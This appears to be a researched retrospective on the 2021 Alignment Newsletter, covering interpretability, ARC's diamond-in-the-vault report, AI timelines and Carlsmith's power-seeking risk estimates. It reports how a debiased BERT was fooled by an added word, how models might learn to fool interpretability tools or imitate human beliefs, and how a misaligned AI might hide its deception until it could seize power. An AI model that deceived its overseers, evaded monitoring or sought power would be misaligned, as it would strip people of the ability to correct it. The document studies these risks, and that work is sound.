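| The top-rated photograph belongs to the secret class | 44% correct | 72% correct |
| The top-rated photograph belongs to another class | 31% correct | 57% correct |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so people learned almost nothing from the features of the ordinary model.

A language model called Toxic-BERT flagged comments as toxic partly because they mentioned groups such as Christians. A later version, Debiased-BERT, was meant to fix this, but the method showed that it had learned to treat such words as strong evidence that a comment was not toxic. Wong and colleagues could get a toxic comment past it by adding the word "christianity".

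Shah liked the design of the experiments more than the results. He wrote that people who really understood the model should score over 95% on the prediction test. He also told readers that highlighting the paper did not mean he thought it was the most useful one on interpretability. He had seen a blog post about it and liked it, but he did not generally follow the interpretability literature because there was so much of it.

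### What Olah wanted researchers to do next

In the autumn, Open Philanthropy announced a grant programme that included a call for interpretability research, written by Olah. Olah divided safety problems into those that developers can anticipate and those that they cannot. Testing and human feedback might deal with the former. Programmers normally catch unanticipated problems by reading the code, but a trained network comes without readable code, which reverse engineering might supply. As a small example, researchers found neurons in CLIP related to mental health, pregnancy and disability, although most work on bias looked only at a few categories such as race and gender.

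Olah set an ambitious target, to fully understand one modern network. InceptionV1 was the closest, at about 30% of its neurons. Researchers could also build a new network that was easier to understand, provided that it performed as well as an ordinary one and was just as easy to train. He suggested three main lines of work:

- **Finding more features and circuits.** Researchers could apply the existing methods to parts of a network that nobody had studied.
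- **Scaling up.** The curve circuits were the largest that anyone had reverse engineered. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 3.5 million times as many. Olah hoped for more shortcuts like the symmetry in the curve circuits, or for a way to isolate the small part of a model that matters for safety.
- **Dealing with neurons that encode several concepts.** If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, an auditor can see the bias. It is much harder to interpret a neuron for wheels, women and trees that excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls.

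One theory is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores them as combinations of neurons. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together means a cat, 1 and 3 a chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Looking at neuron 1 alone would then be misleading.

Shah summarised the call in Alignment Newsletter #168 and recommended reading it in full. Of the four areas in the programme, he thought this one had the most obvious route to reducing risk, because people who understand a network's algorithm have a much better chance of catching problems, even if the network is working against them. He added that it was one of the few areas where "nearly everyone agrees" that more progress would be especially valuable.

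There was less agreement about how to make progress. Olah particularly wanted proposals for scaling to larger models, while Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that year, was most excited about work on small parts of models without much concern for scale. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Christiano wrote that he was much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier. He was unsure whether it would hold up if developers used it in training, since a model trained to score well on an interpretability tool might learn to fool it. But he thought the tools would be very useful anyway, because they could give an early warning.

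### Anthropic's first year

By then Olah had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Issues #168 to #171, published that autumn, do not name the company, although #168 summarised Olah's call and #169 linked to a post in which Andy Jones, an Anthropic engineer, urged other engineers to work on AI safety.

Timing explains part of this, because Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda, Catherine Olsson and colleagues, on 22 December 2021, two weeks after the newsletter's last issue of the year. The paper extended the circuits approach from images to text. The team studied tiny language models with no more than two layers, and removed the ordinary neurons to leave only attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Some of these heads search the earlier text for the current word and predict that whatever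 followed it before will follow it again.

The paper would have interested Shah's readers, given his question in March about circuits in language, but he did not summarise it in 2022 either. Issue #173, published that July, covered DeepMind's Gopher paper, also from December 2021, but mentioned Anthropic only in a job notice.

### The diamond in the vault

ARC's report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, came out on 14 December 2021, six days after #170. In it, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating doors, locks and other machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. The owners can watch the vault through a camera.

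One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the camera will show after a given series of actions. The system then chooses actions that lead to a video its owners would like. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video will still look perfect. A good predictor may well represent the theft internally, because it needs to keep track of what happens in the vault to predict the video. The owners want to extract this knowledge.

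They could train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" To train it, people would watch many videos, answer the question themselves whenever they felt sure, and reward the reporter for giving the same answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu noted that two very different reporters could pass this training. One, a direct translator, answers using the information about the diamond in the predictor's internal state. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

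| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label the first two situations correctly, but both reporters give the same answers there. The reporters differ only when the camera shows a false picture, and people would label those cases incorrectly. Adding those cases to the training data would make the problem worse, because it would reward the human simulator for matching the wrong labels.

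The report is structured as a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other looks for a situation in which it would fail. For example, developers could give the labellers AI assistants to help them spot tricks. That would catch some thefts, but the reporter could learn to simulate a person with an assistant, and a sufficiently clever theft might fool both the person and the assistant. Developers could also favour simpler reporters, hoping that honest translation is simpler than imitating a person. But if the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours, translating them could be harder. Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a method that would work even in the worst case they could think of, but did not find one. A critic could reasonably reply that this worst case may never arise in real networks.

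Shah had touched on similar problems during the year. He suggested that CLIP "knows" more than its label reveals, and he covered Cotra's proposal to practise getting GPT-3 to use knowledge that its overseers lack. But only Alignment Newsletter #171, in January 2022, mentioned the ELK report. It announced that ARC would pay $5,000 to $50,000 for promising proposals submitted by the end of January. Shah thought the contest was a particularly good way for people to find out whether they were suited to theoretical alignment research, because even someone with little background could get up to speed in tens of hours. He offered to summarise the report, but made "no promises".

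Neither Alignment Newsletter #172 nor #173, both from July, contained the summary. By then the contest was long over. ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes.

### What came of both ideas

Researchers made some progress on neurons that encode several concepts by training a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. When they applied this to InceptionV1, they found additional curve detectors for orientations that fell between those covered by the original neurons. The field then attracted funding and grew from a handful of people to hundreds. But in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Nanda, who had moved to Google DeepMind, said that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. He saw no way to understand AI systems deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy very capable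 ones.

OpenAI tried building networks that are easier to read, as Olah had suggested. Its method resembles the sparse final layer in #151 but applies to the whole network. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes how OpenAI trained language models similar to GPT-2 while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) shows the complete circuit that one model used to close a string in code. Sparse training is inefficient, so these models do not meet Olah's condition that a readable network should be as easy to train as an ordinary one. OpenAI therefore also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that researchers could study the sparse model instead of the dense one, but had only preliminary results.

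Shah later co-authored a paper on latent knowledge, *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), with Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues. Other researchers had proposed finding what a language model knows by looking for an internal signal that is consistent in the way truth is, so that if a statement counts as true, its negation counts as false. Farquhar and colleagues proved that many other signals are equally consistent. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, the method could pick up Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. ARC had worried about much the same confusion between what is true and what somebody believes.

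In more recent experiments, researchers already know the answer they are trying to elicit. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it, and then tried to recover that fact. One of the most effective methods was to write the beginning of an answer and let the model finish it. This work is useful for auditing, but the owners of the vault do not know what happened to the diamond, so they have no known answer to check against.

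ARC is still working on the theory. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes tools that would explain a model's algorithms as training produces them and flag deception, so that developers could train against it. One optional tool would check whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". In the vault example, it would have to tell a video that looks fine because the diamond is there from one that looks fine because a thief has covered the camera.

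## What did it say about AI timelines, takeoff and catastrophic risk?

In 2021, the newsletter's usual reference on AI timelines was bio anchors, a forecasting method that Ajeya Cotra had published in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Cotra used it to estimate when a developer could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Shah had explained the method in #121, on 14 October 2020, and eleven of the 39 issues in 2021 linked to Cotra's post.

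### Dates from biology

Nobody knows how much computation that would take, so Cotra took some guesses from nature. The method has four steps:

1. Work out several amounts of computation that might be enough. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, count six biological frameworks. One uses the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Three use the cost of training a neural network comparable to the brain, and differ in how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Another bases the network's number of parameters on the size of the human genome. The most demanding adds up the computation in all animals' brains over evolutionary history.
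2. Decide how likely each amount is to be right. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they are all much too low.
3. Project how much effective computation a developer can afford in year t: E(t) = spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms.
4. Add up the probability from step 2 that falls on amounts no larger than E(t). This is the chance of transformative AI by year t.

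Training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ operations. The lowest of the three neural network anchors required around 10³¹ with 2020 algorithms, 100 million times as many. But spending, hardware performance and algorithmic efficiency were all growing exponentially, so the gap could close within decades. The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that these results had been close to her overall view at the time.

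Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the method in a long essay in late 2021. He did not trust the anchors, and he thought that if current methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would invent better ones first. A commenter under Cotra's post had defended the method because it assumes little. Someone who thinks that data will be the bottleneck, for example, can enter a higher requirement and a different trend. This makes the method useful for organising disagreements, but the accuracy of the resulting date still depends on the numbers entered.

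### Could growth really speed up that much?

In June 2021, Shah highlighted *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), which tried to check such forecasts against economics. It examined whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year by 2100, about ten times the current rate and fast enough to double the economy in under three years.

In *What economic growth theory has to say about transformative AI* (issue #154), Shah (2021) explained the main argument as a feedback loop: more output supports more people, more people have more ideas, and better ideas raise output. Growth sped up over thousands of years, then levelled off about a century ago, when people stopped having more children as they became richer. If AI can also produce ideas, more output can once again lead to more ideas. Davidson found that economists had mostly failed to build models in which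 growth stays exponential while the population grows slowly. Most of the models he examined predicted explosive growth once he assumed that AI could replace human workers.

Davidson took some objections to explosive growth seriously. There was no sign of it yet, which he thought made it less likely in the next couple of decades. A few essential tasks that AI cannot do might hold back growth, as might the time it takes to run experiments or move raw materials. He was less troubled by the objection that ideas are getting harder to find, because the models already account for this and still predict explosive growth.

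The prediction of much faster growth depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI can do essentially every task. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic research, supports the link between full automation and such growth, but finds that automating research alone might not be enough. Shah, who warned readers that he was not an economist, preferred to think of AI as automation when predicting how it would enter the economy, and as agents with goals when considering how it might go wrong. He added that if different AI systems do different jobs, teaching them humanity's "true values" may not be very useful, because most jobs have little to do with those values.

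Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, addressed a more general doubt in the series covered in Alignment Newsletter #166 (October 2021). If AI transforms the world soon, this may be the most important century in history, which is a suspicious thing for people living in it to believe. Karnofsky replied that the alternatives are strange too. Even if humanity spreads through the galaxy only after 100,000 years, we would still be living in the most important 100,000-year period out of tens of thousands. The other possibility is that humanity never spreads through the galaxy, and Karnofsky thought it unreasonable to be 99% sure of that.

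He also argued that ordinary growth cannot last. At 2% a year, the economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. That is several of today's world economies for every atom in our galaxy, though Shah's summary said for every atom in the universe. The observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms, and matching that number would take roughly another 1,100 years of growth. Either way, 2% growth can continue for only a tiny part of a history that might last billions of years, so the present is already unusual.

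Shah especially liked this argument because it did not rely on any controversial claim about AI. He had been uneasy with how grand the claims about AGI sounded, and the argument made him significantly more comfortable with them. Some unease remained, since being so early in a long history might instead suggest that we live in a simulation or that something will almost certainly wipe us out. The argument also doesn't show how 2% growth will end. Growth could slow to nothing over several centuries without exploding, so the case for an explosion still depends on work like Davidson's and Cotra's.

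### Six claims and a 5% risk

The last issue of 2021, #170, led with a report by Joe Carlsmith on whether AI might take power from people. Cotra, Davidson, Karnofsky and Carlsmith all worked at Open Philanthropy, so their agreement that the subject was serious counts for less than if they had worked at four separate institutions.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) considered systems that outperform the best people at some important tasks (such as science or military strategy), make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and understand what gaining power would allow them to do. He split the argument for existential risk into six claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

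| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% | 5% |
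| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Much of the argument depends on the third claim, and Carlsmith considered how developers might avoid the problem. They could keep systems specialised, give them only short-term goals, or stop them from learning after release, but each of these makes a product less useful. They could use systems only in situations known to be safe, but a more capable system has more options in any situation. They could also correct mistakes afterwards, if people still had enough power to do so.

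Shah called Carlsmith's report a great investigation. He estimated the probabilities himself without looking at Carlsmith's and got a total of 3%, then decided that his probability for the fourth claim was too low and raised the total to about 4%. He was somewhat more optimistic about the remedies, but thought the difference from Carlsmith's 5% was tiny compared with the uncertainty.

The same issue included *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* by Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low. He expected AI to arrive sooner and alignment to remain unsolved. He also doubted that misaligned AI would first cause trillions of dollars of damage without ending the world, because few systems would be able to do that much damage but unable to end the world.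 He thought people would carry on even after such a warning, as they had after COVID-19 with research that makes viruses more dangerous.

His most general objection was that splitting an argument into many claims biases the answer downward. Someone who gives six claims 80% each, which feels quite confident, ends up with a combined probability of 26%. People may also forget to raise their estimates for later claims on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true, and a catastrophe can happen in ways that skip a claim. Carlsmith had accepted the last point and said he would add a couple of percentage points for it. But the direction of the bias depends on which outcome is split into claims. Someone who listed six things that must all go right for humanity to survive would get a low chance of survival by the same arithmetic. The table is more useful for finding where people disagree.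 For instance, raising the third claim from 40% to 80% doubles the total to about 10%.

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Other critics think the argument is weaker than it looks. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to attempts to prove that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power. One of those attempts is by Alex Turner, whose supermarket argument Shah had covered in #153. Carlsmith's argument is informal, but it still depends on the general tendency that those theorems were meant to establish.

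### The debates of late 2021

Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic than Carlsmith, and in late 2021 he argued about it at length with other researchers. Shah summarised two of these debates in Alignment Newsletter #171, published in January 2022.

Richard Ngo, one of the newsletter's former summarisers, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky argued that once AGI is possible, some careless developer will destroy the world unless somebody uses AI to prevent it first. He said that either outcome requires plans that change the world, and that such plans work only if the planner forecasts consequences, anticipates obstacles and finds ways around them. He expected developers to eventually get systems that reason like this because they keep selecting for more impressive results. But in his view that selection does not determine the systems' goals, and surviving and gaining power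 help achieve most goals. Ngo suggested several ways to avoid this outcome.

| Ngo's suggestion | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|
| Get alignment research from AI that is too limited to destroy the world | AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly dangerous already |
| Build AI that states plans without carrying them out | People could carry out a plan they do not understand, and it could kill them |
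| Constrain how AI reasons, or make it aim for plans with certain properties, such as deference to a user | This is possible, but it tends to weaken the reasoning, and the first AGI probably won't be built that way |

Shah agreed "violently" that this kind of reasoning was a major danger and that developers would end up building systems capable of it, but he gave three reasons for being more optimistic. Measures like Ngo's might not solve the problem, but they raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal, perhaps enough for people to use AI to make the world safe first. A system's goals might also turn out good enough without much effort. And he expected developers to coordinate somewhat to avoid the riskiest choices.

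He wished the two had spent more time on whether safe AI can do useful alignment research, since his first reason depended on it. Shah and Yudkowsky discussed an earlier version of the summary in a separate exchange. Shah was already optimistic in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), where he gave an extremely rough 90% chance that things would turn out well even without extra work by people concerned about the long-term future.

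Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Yudkowsky expected it to be abrupt. He compared it to a machine that may do nothing until the last of its 20 parts goes in, and to a lump of uranium that changes little as more is added, until it explodes. He also argued that fairly small changes separate chimpanzees from humans, yet only humans built a civilisation. He expected that a misaligned AI that could hide only 95% of its deception would wait to act until it could hide all of it. He also thought that regulation would keep useful AI from visibly speeding up the economy before takeoff.

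Christiano expected smoother progress. He argued that when many people work hard to improve some measure, it tends to rise steadily, because no single idea adds much more than earlier ones did. Researchers can therefore forecast progress from past returns and the amount of effort going in. He also argued that bad versions of a valuable product come before good ones. Codex, for example, was a bad coding assistant, and by the time a good one existed, a great many people would be working on the problem and few easy gains would be left.

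Shah thought the two were mostly talking past each other. He believed all of these ideas to some degree and was not sure that either man would strongly reject any of them. This is reasonable, since a system's abilities can improve smoothly while what it does with them changes suddenly. That still leaves open whether people will get a useful warning.

### How the forecasts have held up

The coding results that the newsletter reported in 2021 quickly became out of date. In September 2021, Alignment Newsletter #164 covered APPS, a set of programming problems compiled by Dan Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues. GPT-3 solved 0.2% of the introductory problems, meant for people with a year or two of experience. The best model, GPT-Neo, solved 3.9%, and no model solved a competition problem. Models did better on a separate set of short Python exercises, but even there, a model nearly as large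 as GPT-3 correctly predicted a program's output only 21% of the time after extra training for that task. By February 2026, AI systems could do many tasks that take people hours, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and by the end of that year they often finished software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more.

Alignment Newsletter #169 included Matthew Barnett's forecast for language models. He measured how well successive models predicted text, drew a line through the results, and calculated when it would reach estimates of the limit for English. He concluded that either the trend would soon break or human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two. Shah broadly agreed, but thought the dates should be a bit later because he expected growth in computation to slow. It did not slow in the next few years. According to Astral Codex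 Ten, the computation used for training grew about 3.6 times a year. Shah also predicted that transformative AI would come significantly later than human-level language models, which is still unresolved.

In July 2022, #173 reported a result that seemed to support both shorter and longer timelines. DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed Gopher for the same training computation, with a quarter as many parameters and four times as much training data. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times data. Earlier research had suggested putting most of any increase in computation into parameters, but the Chinchilla team found that parameters and data should grow equally. Training a model with ten times as many parameters would then take about 100 times the computation, compared with about 22 times under the older rule.

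Shah wrote that someone extrapolating from recent progress should therefore expect transformative AI sooner, because developers could get more from the same computers. But several of Cotra's anchors start with a brain-sized network, and training one now looked likely to require more computation. Changing only the training estimate would move the forecast later, and Shah was not sure whether the required network size should change too.

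In practice, better algorithms mattered more. According to Astral Codex Ten, in 2025 John Crox compared the forecast with later data and found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, but far off on algorithms. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with a halving time of around three years, but the real figure for leading models was under eight months. Effective computation grew 10.7 times a year instead of the expected 3.6, which compounds to a more than 200-fold difference over five years. When Crox put the new figures into a 2023 version of the model, by Davidson, its estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to about 2030. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

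People still disagree about whether this vindicates the method. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, thinks that the structure was sound and one bad input spoiled the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) sides with Yudkowsky. It argues that rough estimates work when each guess is off by about a factor of two, but that averaging does not help if the guesses have no connection to the truth, and it notes that nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor. It also argues that letting models reason for longer before answering changed how AI improves, which is roughly what Yudkowsky had expected some new idea to do. A commenter pointed out that this longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring people.

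David Schneider-Joseph made another criticism, which appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier, when the algorithms were far worse. This is a serious problem for a forecast that starts from the state of algorithms in 2020, and correcting the growth rate does not fix it.

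By February 2026, most forecasts for AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most people who forecast later dates expected current methods to fail, whereas Cotra had assumed they would work with enough computation. If AGI arrives in the 2050s, her date will have been about right, but probably not for the reasons she gave.

Events bear most directly on the second of Carlsmith's six claims, that there are strong incentives to build systems that plan and act. Companies now sell such systems as agents. Faster progress also makes his 65% for the first claim look low. No misaligned system has caused a trillion dollars of damage, so his last three claims remain untested, as does Soares's doubt that a warning of that size would come first. Ngo's hope has been partly tested, because AI already helps with research and has not caused a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's reply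 was about AI that helps enough to solve alignment, and nobody has shown that current systems can do that.
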